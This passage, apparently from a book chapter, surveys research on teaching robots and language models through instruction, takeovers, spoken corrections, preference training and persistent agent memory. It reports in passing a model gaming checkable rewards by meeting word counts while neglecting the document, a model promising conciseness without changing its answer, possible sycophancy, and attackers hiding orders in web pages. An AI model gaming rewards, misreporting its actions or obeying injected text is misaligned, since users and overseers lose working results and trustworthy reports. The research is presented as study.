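The program needed the simulation to learn a general rule from a single case, and the simulation relied on the program's existing knowledge of its actions. The researchers tested this by deleting facts such as that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The program could then no longer determine why the lesson had succeeded, so it used rough guesses and learned a rule that applied only to blocks and ignored their size.

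For instructions about situations other than the current one, the program ran the same simulation from a hypothetical starting point. Tutors often give such instructions; they made up 119 of the 508 in a transcript of a student learning to use a flight simulator. When a tutor told Instructo-Soar never to grasp green blocks, it simulated grasping one, predicted no harm, and asked the tutor for a reason. If the tutor answered "Trust me", it learned to avoid holding green blocks. If the tutor explained that green blocks are explosive, it learned to avoid grasping anything explosive, so the tutor could later stop it from grasping blue blocks just by saying that they were explosive too.

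Huffman and Laird wanted tutors to talk only about the world, so they needed an architecture whose parts matched what tutors talk about. They used Soar, whose rules propose actions, choose between them, predict their effects, recognise when they are finished, and draw conclusions about the present state. Their system, Instructo-Soar, could learn all five kinds of rule from instruction. They rejected teaching at the level of a neural network because a network's numbers are too far from anything a tutor would mention, but they allowed that a network might run underneath such a system.

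Instructo-Soar met seven of the 11 requirements its designers had set, two of them only in part. It understood a limited range of sentences, its simulated senses were perfect, and the tutor could not interrupt it. It also could not recover from wrong knowledge. After learning never to grasp red blocks, it could not accept an exception for those with safety signs. A person could teach it new tasks quickly but could do little to correct what it had already learned. Huffman and a colleague soon built a version that could repair overly general rules and handle simple interruptions.

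### From hand-written vocabularies to language models

Researchers now call this approach interactive task learning. A person teaches a machine a task through conversation or other natural interaction, and the machine builds knowledge that people can read and change. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, an older paper posted online in 2025, describes a Soar agent that also learned what words refer to. The agent asked its mentor questions and learned to connect "red" or "cylinder" with what it perceived, "right of" with how objects lined up, and "move" with a sequence of simpler actions. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016) extended this kind of teaching to simple puzzles and games.

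The main obstacle was how much knowledge designers had to write by hand. *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) describes how Rosie, a successor to Instructo-Soar, understood only a restricted form of English. While learning noughts and crosses, it asked its teacher, "What are the verb and parameter arguments associated with this action?" Other systems needed a hand-made dictionary for each subject and failed on synonyms or small grammatical mistakes. This violated the requirement that tutors should not need to know about the learner's data structures.

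Lawley and MacLellan's system, VAL, used a language model only to interpret instructions. The model split a sentence into steps, matched each one to a known action and picked out the objects. If no known action matched a step, VAL asked how to do it, and kept asking until it reached one of two built-in actions, walking to an object or pressing the space bar. It stored the result as a tree of named steps and carried them out without the language model. When the researchers let a language model handle the whole task, it made up steps that the game did not include, such as washing a knife.

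Twelve people tried to teach VAL to make onion soup in a cooking video game. Nine succeeded, two got as far as cooking the soup, and one made no progress. Software crashes stopped two of the three who failed. Ten people used the undo button, typically about six times. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the share of actions that VAL matched correctly from 82% to 97%, so better models have presumably removed much of the remaining trouble with wording. But everyone in the trial had a lot of programming experience, and VAL could not learn conditions such as "if the pot is full".

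VAL still needed its designers to supply the two basic actions and the game to supply a complete list of objects. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) observes that such systems work best with software or in simulations.

### Taking over the controls

A robot in a real kitchen gets camera images instead of a list of objects, and nobody can write down exactly how a wet plate looks just before it slips. A person can still correct the neural network that controls the robot by taking over, getting the robot out of trouble and handing back control.

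*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for teaching robots through human demonstration and correction. To teach a task, a person first spends about five minutes driving the robot by remote control to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of non-success. A small network learns from these to recognise when the task is done, and its output serves as the reward. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. Whenever it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake, the person takes over with a 3D mouse, and their movements replace the robot's until they let go.

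The recordings go into two stores, one for the demonstrations and takeovers and one for everything that happened during practice, including the takeovers. Each round of learning draws half of its examples from each store. Suppose a person has demonstrated 2,500 steps and taken over for 500, while the robot has made 17,500 steps of its own. A takeover step is then one of 3,000 in the first store and one of 18,000 in the second, so training draws it seven times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

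HIL-SERL does not simply copy these steps. Like the algorithm that taught Sophie to bake, it estimates how much reward each action leads to. The takeovers show it a way to succeed from places where it was failing, and it can then look for a better one. Luo and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over and the policy copies what they do. Both methods got the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The table gives results for five of the tasks:

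| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across the ten individual tasks that allowed this comparison, HG-DAgger succeeded 54% of the time on average, while HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Luo and colleagues measured help by the share of each attempt under human control, not the number of takeovers. This share fell to zero by the end of training with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger.

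The robot needed takeovers for some tasks but not others. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never completed the dashboard task, but it flipped an object in a pan every time.

The method also requires some skill from the teacher. Luo and colleagues recommend specific corrections and warn against repeated long takeovers that carry the robot to success. Such takeovers make the learner overestimate how much reward to expect, which can make training unstable, so an owner who finished the job each time could harm the training without knowing it. Each task also needs its own success detector and training, so hours of work with a memory card would not help the robot with bowls.

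### What a takeover tells the learner

When a person takes over from a robot, the timing implies that the robot was doing something wrong, but HIL-SERL learns directly only from the person's movements. According to *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), systems of this type treat all the steps of an attempt alike when a takeover leads to success, so the mistake that led to the takeover can get credit for the later success.

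*Res-HIL* (2026) uses the moment a person takes over to adjust the reward, and the person's movements as examples to learn from. It leaves the original policy unchanged and learns only a correction to add to that policy's movements. This preserves what the robot has already learned, but it works only if the original policy is reasonably good. In Luo and colleagues' tests, an earlier method of the same kind succeeded in 97% of flipping trials but failed every trial with the memory card and the dashboard. The copied policy it was correcting was too poor at those two tasks.

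Other successors are designed to demand less of the person. *GAINS* (2026) learns from takeovers that come late or follow no consistent rule, as real ones often do. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to reduce the labour of having someone watch throughout training. The researchers studied when people step in, for instance when the robot is about to hit an obstacle, and automated the response. An automatic rescue, however, cannot convey a preference that only the owner knows.

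### Why spoken correction led to two levels

Most owners would find it easier to say "a bit lower" than to steer a robot arm. But if a network outputs only a stream of joint positions, those words don't give it an example of the right output. Someone also has to supply the matching movement, as Kwon and colleagues did with their brief pushes.

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which start out as models of images and text and then learn to output movements. In a single-level, or flat, design, the policy is

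π(A | I, q, ℓ),

the probability of a short sequence of movements A, given the camera images I, the positions of the joints q and the instruction ℓ. A two-level design adds an intermediate step z:

π_high(z | I, ℓ) × π_low(A | I, q, z).

A high-level planner uses images of the scene to pick a step, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level controller moves the arm to carry it out. If the planner passes the step to the controller as a phrase, a person can replace it with one of their own, and the controller will act on it immediately. The images and the person's phrase also form a complete training example for the planner, with no movement data needed.

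In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built such a system for a two-armed robot. The robot packed three objects into a small plastic bag, made trail mix and scrubbed sticky sweets off a plate. When the robot made a mistake, a person said "stop" and then gave a correction such as "move to the left". The system saved the correction with the images from that moment and the two seconds before, to allow for the person's reaction time. The researchers later fine-tuned the planner on these corrections and left the controller unchanged.

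While people were correcting the robot, its success rates at the different stages of bag packing were 25 to 50 percentage points higher than before. After fine-tuning, they were 20 to 45 points higher than before without human help. The fine-tuned planner also issued its own corrections, such as telling the arm to open the gripper wider before trying again. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, but they had practice with the robot because they had also recorded the demonstrations.

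Most of the remaining failures came from the controller. Even when a person chose the steps, the robot was far from perfect, and the fine-tuned planner did nearly as well as the person. Verbal instructions can only trigger movements the controller can make, so the controller's skills limit what an owner can teach this way.

Shi and colleagues also trained a flat policy on the same demonstrations. It packed the first object in 25% of 20 trials, compared with 65% for the two-level system before any corrections. The two were closer on the other tasks. They differed by one trial at each stage of cleaning the plate, and the flat policy succeeded in one more trial than the two-level system at adding the first ingredient of the trail mix. The two-level design was most useful late in long tasks, where the planner could respond to earlier mistakes.

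### One network that answers two questions

A single network can handle both levels of a two-level design. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained one large network that, at every moment, first predicts a phrase for the next motion, such as "move arm forward", and then works out the exact movement from that phrase, the task and the image. A program generated over 2,500 such phrases from the arm's recorded movements, without human labelling.

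On eight difficult tasks, with ten trials each, RT-H succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than RT-2, a flat model of the same design. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, so some of the benefit came from the words themselves. Shi and colleagues got a similar result with their robot. A model trained on text can use the resemblance between "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and up", which arbitrary numbers don't show.

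Belkhale and colleagues then compared correction by voice or keyboard with correction by remote control, using 30 corrected attempts at each task. RT-H, which learned from the spoken or typed phrases, improved, while RT-2, which learned by copying the remote-control takeovers, fell from 25% success to 13%. That left RT-2 about 50 points behind RT-H. The researchers suspected that the person's movements were too different from the original training data. With a spoken correction, the robot's own controller produces the movement, so only the choice of motion has to change.

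Takeovers can still teach well, since HIL-SERL reached near-perfect results with them. But HIL-SERL practised one task for an hour or more with a reward to guide it, while RT-2 copied a small set of corrections in a single round and had to keep many other skills intact. The RT-H result is probably more relevant to an owner who has half an hour and a robot that already does many jobs.

After the corrections, RT-H got worse at one task, putting a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It grasped the packet but then kept choosing "close gripper", apparently because that phrase appeared too often in the corrections.

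### Feedback that depends on what the robot sees

The corrections in these two systems were mostly commands that the controller could carry out directly. People also say things like "that's not trash", which names no movement. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to handle such remarks. It uses the scene and the conversation to choose a new step every second, or as soon as the person speaks. If the robot is holding a bowl when the person says "that's not trash", the planner commands the arm to put the bowl back.

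Few recordings exist of people interrupting robots in this way, so the researchers used a language model to generate the remarks. They gave it images from demonstrations, with labels such as "pick up the lettuce", and asked what a person might have said just before. Without this generated data, the planner ignored remarks like "this is not trash" and put forbidden ingredients in sandwiches.

The study's comparison with a flat policy was fairer than most, because one flat version was trained on the same data, including the invented remarks. That version still often went back to clearing everything when told to clear away only the yellowish things, and it handled remarks made partway through a task poorly. The evaluators did not know which system they were watching, but they had to guess the flat policy's intended actions from its movements.

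The arm performed almost flawlessly when an expert chose the steps instead of the planner. The bottleneck here was the choice of steps, whereas in *Yell At Your Robot* it was the controller. Engineers who want a more teachable robot therefore have to find out which level is failing, and a two-level design lets them test this by having a person choose the steps.

Like the coached kitchen robots before fine-tuning, Hi Robot does not learn from a remark, so the owner would have to repeat it next time.

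### Plans that the arm may not follow

Because the planner's output is in words, the owner can also read what the robot is about to do. RT-H can display its next motion so that the person knows what to correct. But the displayed words may not determine the movement. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that when a controller receives the plan along with the planner's internal information about the scene and the instruction, ordinary training does not force it to use the plan. It may learn to produce the right movements from its other inputs, and changing the plan would then have little effect.

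Hi Robot reduces this risk by giving its controller only the planner's phrase, not the owner's original request. RT-H gives its controller both the phrase and the request, which lets "move arm forward" mean something slightly different for a napkin and a jar. A spoken correction tests whether the words affect what the robot does. RT-H generally followed such corrections, even when the researchers asked for motions that made no sense for the task, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close.

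Later designs vary what the planner passes to the controller and how much computation goes into choosing it. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner can use its first proposal for the next subtask or take more computing time to choose one. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains the controller to accept many kinds of command, which addresses the weakness that limited *Yell At Your Robot*. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the intermediate step can also be a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal. An owner could still inspect either one, and perhaps redraw the path.

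Some two-level robots pass numbers between their levels instead of phrases that an owner could read or replace. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes one such system, Helix from the company Figure AI, in which a slower planning network sends a set of numbers to a controller that runs 200 times a second.

### The structure that instruction called for

Instructo-Soar is built from rules and the talking robots from neural networks, but they have a similar middle layer. In each, steps are named in ordinary words, a person can supply a different step during the task, and the lesson changes which step comes next without changing the basic skills. Huffman and Laird had suggested that networks might run underneath a system that people teach at the level of objects and actions, and *Yell At Your Robot* comes close to that arrangement.

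The learned systems can handle real camera images, but they lost some of Instructo-Soar's abilities. Instructo-Soar stopped and asked when it met an unknown command, whereas a neural controller outputs some movement for any phrase, whether or not it has the skill. Hi Robot's planner can ask the user to clarify a request, but its only information about what the arm can do comes from its training examples. The learned systems also cannot work out from one lesson why an instruction helped, so they need many corrections where Instructo-Soar needed one.

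Robots have learned from people without this middle layer, most clearly when people take over control. HIL-SERL's policy maps images to movements with no readable step in between. Its designers put the structure into the training instead, with the success detector, the separate store of human data, and a low-level safety system that limits the arm's force.

A single network can also follow spoken corrections. Google Research's *Talking to Robots in Real Time* describes one that pushes blocks around a table, with an estimated average success rate of 93.5% across 87,000 different instructions. People talked it through jobs lasting several minutes, such as arranging the blocks into a smiley face, but they had to plan the steps themselves.

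Shi, Ichter and colleagues suggest merging their two levels, which have almost the same architecture, into one model that first chooses a step and then acts, much as RT-H does. Together with Helix, this suggests that spoken correction depends on an intermediate step in words that really controls the movement, not on the number of networks.

General-purpose models may soon make specially built planners unnecessary. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that the most advanced ones can now choose a robot's movements directly from its observations, though their reliability varies by task. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a contest for simulated household robots. The entry used a learned policy for most tasks but gave 14 to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some that the policy could not. An owner could correct such an agent in writing, as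 programmers already do with coding agents, but the correction would last only as long as the model kept following it.

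## Tests of how well language models follow and retain instructions

If a general-purpose language model ran the household robot, the owner could teach the robot only as well as the model followed written instructions. A model that has only learned to predict text follows them unreliably. Given "Explain how to stack bowls by size", it may continue with another question, because many web pages list questions one after another. Engineers have to train it further before it will answer the request.

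### From predicting text to answering requests

In the first step of the standard method, people write good responses to a range of requests, and engineers fine-tune the model on them. This also improves the model on tasks outside the examples. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes a 137-billion-parameter model that was trained on more than 60 tasks explained in words. It then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not been trained on.

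Judging answers is quicker than writing them, so people next compare answers that the model has produced. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. It uses the same formula as the comparison of robot clips, which engineers often write in terms of the difference in scores:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

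If the reward model scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Its training loss is −ln of the probability it gave the chosen answer. The loss is 0.13 if they choose A and 2.13 if they choose B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more.

Finally, the language model practises by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward. The reward model can be badly wrong about answers unlike any that people compared, so engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

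reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability).

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points.

Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this could work with modern neural networks. They asked people to choose between two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. In 2022 OpenAI applied the three-stage method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For this purpose, a modest amount of human teaching helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. Kutomanov notes that instruction following has been a goal in training widely used models ever since.

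### Written principles and automatic checks

A reward model condenses thousands of choices into a network that nobody can read. Later methods put some of the teaching into documents. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against one principle, and rewrites it. Engineers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model compare pairs of answers according to the principles, and use its choices in preference training. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. In 2024 it described deliberative alignment, which trains models to recall the relevant parts of a written safety specification and reason about them before answering.

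Anyone can read and dispute these principles, as with the sentences in McCarthy's advice taker, but the principles affect the model only through training. Deleting a line from the constitution doesn't change the model until engineers retrain it, and they then have to test its behaviour to find out whether it has learned the change.

Programs can also supply the reward when an instruction is easy to check, such as "use the word 'tournament' at least three times". Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found in *LIFT* that a model trained this way can learn to earn full reward by satisfying the word counts while neglecting the document it was supposed to write. They built a training set in which most of the reward depends on the body of the document, including what each section must cover. Training on it was much less prone to this failure than training on a widely used set that checks only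 wording and format.

### How many instructions a model can follow at once

An owner's instructions accumulate. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while obeying 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, such as an exact closing sentence and a fixed number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often three of the models obeyed all of them:

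| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some decline is unavoidable, because each added rule is another chance to fail. If each rule succeeds or fails independently, Sonnet's 94% at 10 rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would follow all 40 rules in 77% of essays. It did so in only 24%, which implies a success rate of about 96.5% per rule. So the model also got worse at following each rule as the list grew, even though most of the added rules were of the easier kind.

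How far an instruction reaches matters as well as how many there are. Goldstein and colleagues asked models to draft documents from an outline, with instructions that applied only to particular sections, such as "write this section in German". They compared this with documents that had no outline, where every instruction applied to the whole text. The scores are weighted averages of the instructions met:

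| Model | Instructions tied to sections | Instructions for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 71% |

The strong models did worse on the whole-text tasks, although these contained about a tenth as many instructions. On those tasks, the small GPT-5 nano did as well as GPT-5.5. A person may therefore get better results by saying where each instruction applies. However, a language model judged whether some of the instructions were followed, and its agreement with human judges had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have successors, which may do better.

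*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three format instructions over a conversation and counts an answer as correct only if it follows them all. It includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight tries, so every task is possible. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Most models passed about a third as often with three instructions as with one. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%.

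These scores are lower than those for documents with outlines, partly because one missed instruction fails the whole task. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found that models could still follow most individual instructions when they could seldom follow all of them together. The stricter measure, which requires following all the instructions, is the relevant one for an owner who wants every rule obeyed.

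The result can also depend on the judge. Kutomanov cites a ten-instruction test in which a language model judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while a program checking the same requirements passed 21.3%.

### When instructions conflict

If the robot's manufacturer forbids it to carry knives and a guest tells it to fetch one, the robot has to choose which instruction to follow. Companies put their standing instructions to a language model in a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's first message, and usually want them to take priority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the ability to prioritize the right instruction, called instruction hierarchy, from the ability to follow instructions. A model can be good at carrying out any single request and still choose the wrong one when two conflict. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they hide orders in a web page.

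*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests how eight models respond when the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions about formatting, wording or style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt and some the user, while for others the source of the instruction made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight.

When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but researchers could predict from its internal numbers which it would follow. Shifting those numbers in a chosen direction raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The researchers tested only one model and four conflicts, none about safety, but the results suggest that a designer could detect or influence the choice inside the network. Another approach changes the architecture slightly by adding a marker to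 each piece of text to identify its source.

### Instructions during long tasks

A robot that tidies a house may have to follow an instruction hours after receiving it. Xu and colleagues tested models in conversations with four to ten user messages. They found that conversation length had no measurable effect on how well models followed instructions, and that models broke early instructions no more often than recent ones.

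Models do follow instructions less reliably in much longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) is a benchmark of 50-turn conversations in which every reply must satisfy all the instructions in force. According to Kutomanov, accuracy fell over the conversation by more than 11% with a single instruction and by more than 38% with several. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, so the largest commercial systems may perform better.

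In an earlier study that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the instructions at the end of the input led to a 22-point increase in the share that models followed, so part of the difficulty was finding the instructions among the rest of the input. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes this problem from cases where the model can still recall an instruction but gives way to social pressure in the conversation.

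Agents that work for long periods may also lose an instruction between sessions. If an owner tells a robot "never use bleach on the wooden bowls" and the robot later resumes from a short description of the unfinished washing-up, that description may omit the warning. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a method that stores safety instructions separately and puts the relevant ones back into the model's input when a task resumes.

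An agent can change its behaviour after a correction without doing better at its task. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, added automatic reminders to coding agents that were fixing bugs. For example, an agent that ran the same search three times got a message saying so. Across three models, agents changed course after 62 to 91% of the justified reminders about longer detours. Short reminders worked best overall. Yet the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without reminders.

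### Training a model to use hints

A person may also have to explain what is wrong with an answer, and models do not always use this feedback well. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a user responding to a long explanation with "be concise". One model shortened the explanation, while another promised to be concise from now on but left the explanation unchanged.

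They treated the use of feedback as a skill that training can improve. Their method turns an ordinary mathematics problem into a lesson:

1. A student model attempts the problem, and a program checks its answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model that can see the solution points out a mistake or gives a hint, without revealing the answer.
3. The student tries again, up to a fixed number of turns.
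4. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer and 0 if it runs out of turns. Reinforcement learning then makes successful ways of responding to hints more likely.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. In tests of existing models, the teacher's hints revealed the answer in only about 0.3% of cases.

After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems with feedback. The skill also carried over to other subjects, although the training used only mathematics:

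| Task with a teacher | Original model | Trained on single answers | Trained on hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI visual puzzles | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces programming | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini language puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The version trained on single answers and the version trained with hints both practised mathematics by reinforcement learning, but only the version trained with hints became clearly better at using hints elsewhere. It also did better than the original model on eight of ten further tasks that had no teacher, such as finding a way through a maze, but its score for editing code fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

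The transcripts suggest why the training helped. In one, the original model received a precise correction, defended its answer, and then repeated it word for word. The trained model used each hint to try something different. In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict the teacher's criticisms and could then criticise and improve its own answers without a teacher.

In these lessons, every hint came from a teacher that knew the right answer. A model that learns to defer to such a teacher might also defer to a person who is mistaken. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. After training, the model's parameters stayed fixed during each conversation, so it would not carry what it learned in one conversation into the next.

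### Correcting a coding agent once

Programmers often have to repeat themselves to coding agents. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 32 long transcripts from one person's work over about two months and found 142 cases in which an agent had done something the person had corrected. A typical complaint was that the agent had left temporary files behind again.

They turned some of these cases into 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to respect, and gave six models the earlier lessons in different forms. The average results were:

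| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by a memory system, Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria and a check | 70.1% |

Cutting the list down to the relevant rules did not help, so the list's length was not the main obstacle here. An agent could write the rule in its plan and still leave the files. Stating exactly when each rule applied and then checking the agent's work did help.

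Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce to do this automatically. When a person objects to something, a language model works out whether the objection is meant to last and where it applies. "Be detailed this time" affects only the present task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored rule. TellOnce then tries to write a test for the rule, and discards the test if a second model disagrees about how the test should judge a set of examples. During later tasks, TellOnce can block an action or send work back for revision. If it cannot build a reliable test, it still shows the agent the rule.

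The researchers tested whether corrections lasted by having simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks, freezing what TellOnce had stored, and then giving the agents new tasks without further correction. On a benchmark of work in changing file collections, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one of the user's preferences in 100% of rounds without memory, 81.5% with the best competing memory system, and 39.2% with TellOnce. For the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 98.8%, 88.1% and 68.8%. On travel planning, TellOnce lowered the rate to between 12.6% and 14.5% for all three models tested. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

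A correction can affect later behaviour without changing the model's parameters, but on the harder benchmark more than a third of the rounds still had a repeated fault, even in the best result. The comparison also did not control for the extra computing that TellOnce used.

### What simulated users leave out

The users in those experiments were language models that followed a written profile of preferences. To see how realistic they were, Zhou and colleagues compared them with the recorded work of five researchers. The test covered 357 moments when a researcher had corrected an agent and 433 similar moments when they had not. The simulated users spotted 95.3% of the corrections and stayed silent at 94.0% of the other moments. But when a correction was due, they identified the researcher's preference only 66.8% of the time.

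Nearly half of the moments in this sample were corrections. If people actually made corrections at one moment in ten, about a third of the simulated user's corrections would be unnecessary at the same error rates.

This check tested the simulated user. The five researchers did not try TellOnce, so the check cannot show whether they would have had to repeat themselves less. People may get tired of correcting the same fault, forget what they asked for last week, or give up and do the job by hand, but a simulated user does not. It also has a fixed profile, whereas people often discover what they want by seeing a result they dislike.

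In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each do 20 tasks with an agent. Half the people worked on summaries of scientific papers and half on charts. They could message the agent, change its plan, edit its work directly, and revise the criteria for judging that work. The agent adapted after each task for 20 of the people, but not for the other 10.

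The researchers scored the agent's first attempt at each new task, before the person had helped with it. The score was the share of that person's final criteria that the attempt met:

| Where the agent kept the lessons | Work | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | Summaries | 81.7% | 85.4% |
| Written notes | Charts | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Weights | Summaries | 82.8% | 86.5% |
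| Weights | Charts | 69.0% | 81.1% |

People's edits taught the agent things that their messages did not. In a separate comparison on charts, notes based only on messages raised the score from 66.4% to 68.0%, while notes based on everything people did raised it to 75.6%. An experiment whose simulated users can only write messages would not measure this effect. The agents learned about 70% of what people taught about terminology and surface form, but only a little over 40% of what they taught about framing a problem or fitting the text to its context.

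These results still depend on a language model to apply the criteria, and the people were skilled at the work they judged. Someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher might give less useful corrections.

### Where to keep a correction

A correction can stay in the conversation, go into an external memory, or change the model's parameters, also called its weights. The choice affects what the owner can do about it later:

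| Store | Can a person inspect it? | Can a person undo it? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes, by reading the text | Yes, by giving a new instruction or starting again | Until the conversation ends, and the model may stop following it sooner |
| External memory | Yes, if the system shows its notes or rules | Yes, by editing or deleting one entry | Across conversations, as long as the system finds the entry and the model follows it |
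| Weights | Only indirectly, by testing behaviour | Engineers can restore an earlier copy, but this also removes later lessons | Across conversations without a reminder, though later training may weaken it |

Wang and colleagues used both lasting stores. For external memory, a language model turned each person's actions into notes about facts and preferences, such as "figure titles should be bold", and into step-by-step procedures. People could read and edit these notes.

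For the weights, they used direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method learns from preferences without a separate reward model. It compares the agent's first attempt at a task with the final version that the person accepted, and minimises

−ln σ(β × [ln(new/old probability of the final version) − ln(new/old probability of the first attempt)]).

At the start of training, the new and old probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the final version twice as likely and the first attempt half as likely, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. The method doesn't need to be told why the final version is better, so it can use an edit that the person could not explain. This also means that there is no written statement of the lesson for anyone to check.

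The researchers trained only an adapter, a small add-on to the network. An engineer can restore the original model by removing the adapter, but removing one mistaken lesson would mean retraining the adapter without that lesson.

Keeping lessons as notes and training them into the weights brought similar gains, but different people tested each method, so the results don't show which works better. Agents that kept lessons in their weights needed 63% less input text for summaries and 88% less for charts, because they did not have to read notes before each task. However, fine-tuning can also change behaviour unintentionally, whereas an owner can read a note and delete it. For a household robot, it would make sense to keep a new correction as a rule that the owner can see, and to train it into the weights only after it has proved useful.

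### When the correction is wrong

An owner who corrects an agent by saying "the large bowl is in the top cupboard" may be remembering where the bowl was last week. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that could accept such a correction, reject it, look for itself, or ask the person again.

Let π be the probability that the person is right. The expected losses are

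accepting: (1 − π) × the cost of believing a false correction

rejecting: π × the cost of ignoring a true one.

Looking and asking have drawbacks too. If looking always settles the question, the agent should look whenever the drawbacks of looking are smaller than those of the best alternative.

In one example, the agent had to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person said the saltshaker was in a particular cabinet. The agent had no evidence either way, so π, the probability that the person was right, was 0.5. Either kind of error carried a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting the correction each had an expected loss of 0.5. Asking carried a loss of 0.25 and looking a loss of 0.10, so the agent opened the cabinet. It found only a glass bottle and a plate, and therefore rejected the correction. If π had been 0.95, accepting would have had an expected loss of only 0.05 and would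 have been the best choice.

The agent did better when it estimated π from where objects had usually been in earlier games. It made 4 errors in 308 test situations, compared with 32 for a rule that used the same estimates without looking or asking. It also used less effort than an agent that checked every correction. The experiment did not show whether looking was any better than deciding well when to ask. Repeated requests for approval also burden users outside the simulation, as Mirsky and colleagues point out.

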